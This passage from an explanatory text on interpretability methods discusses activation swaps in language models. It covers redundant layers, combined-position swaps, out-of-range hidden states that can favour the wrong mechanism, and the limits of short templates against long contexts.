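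The 7-billion-parameter Granite finds the answer in two full attention layers, 25 and 35, each with its own block of linear layers before it. Swapping the first block's output moved most of layer 25's attention to the donor's entry but changed only 3% to 6% of the answers, because layer 35 still used the host's question. Swapping the outputs of both blocks redirected 90% to 100% of the answers. The investigator therefore has to check both whether the attention moved and whether the answer changed.

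A swap can fail for a similar reason if it covers only one of two positions. Prakash and colleagues changed whether one character in a story could see what the other did. In Llama-3-70B, swapping the hidden states of the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23, and swapping those of the later question and answer worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap worked alone, but swapping both together did, so those layers would have seemed irrelevant without the combined swap. The researchers attribute this to attention having to match information at the two positions, which fails if only one is changed.

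### Vectors that the model would not normally produce

A swapped vector may come from a real run and still be unusual in its new context. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention produce hidden states outside the model's natural range. These states are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if they activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, especially when that pathway leads to the expected answer.

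Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) tested this by adding hidden pathways to four models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the normal test prompts, so the models' answers to them didn't change. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When they trained distributed alignment search on the altered models, 81% to 100% of its successful swaps on this task worked mainly through added pathways of the kinds that push individual neurons outside their normal range. Choosing directions because they change the answer can evidently favour the wrong mechanism.

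On the pronoun task, successful swaps that used an added pathway tended to be closer to natural hidden states than the other successful swaps, according to two common distance measures, so measuring how unusual the swapped vector was did not identify them. A better test restricts each later neuron to the range of activations it has in normal runs with the same answer. If the swap then stops working, it probably depended on abnormal activity. The test is less reliable when every neuron stays within its range and only their combination is abnormal.

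The problem seems less common in unaltered models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% in one test of subject-verb agreement. That test forced the search to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real information, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary swaps of whole hidden states.

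### Short prompts and long texts

Most of these experiments cover distances much shorter than the contexts of current models. A list of eight word pairs fits in a few dozen tokens, and the sentences about Mary and her sister have about ten words. Researchers prefer such templates because a swap needs two texts of equal length that differ in exactly one respect, and such pairs are rare in ordinary writing. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) includes a test on naturally occurring sentences, but only 20 of them.

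A small change in wording can change which heads a model uses. In CodeLlama-13B, Tang and colleagues compared objects from an initial description, such as "the peach is in Box 1", with objects added later by "Put the watch into Box 1". Many of the heads that fetched the object's name were the same, but those that linked the object to its box were mostly different. A list of heads found with one template may therefore be incomplete for another, even if both express the same relation.

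Distance can change the mechanism too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 500 tokens of filler sentences between neighbouring groups in their lists. The mixture of signals in Gemma-2-2B stayed much the same when the text became ten times longer. But at about 10,000 tokens of filler, the signal from the word in the question was weaker, and position was almost useless for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The filler contained nothing else to keep track of, so a real document of that length might change the mixture even more.

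To study a pronoun that refers to a noun 10,000 tokens back, the investigator can take a natural passage and replace that noun with another of the same token length. Swapping the keys and values at the noun's position between the two versions, in one layer only, tests whether that layer reads from the noun directly. If this has no effect but the same swap at a position close to the pronoun does, the information was probably relayed through that closer position, and the investigator can look for the long-distance step in an earlier layer.
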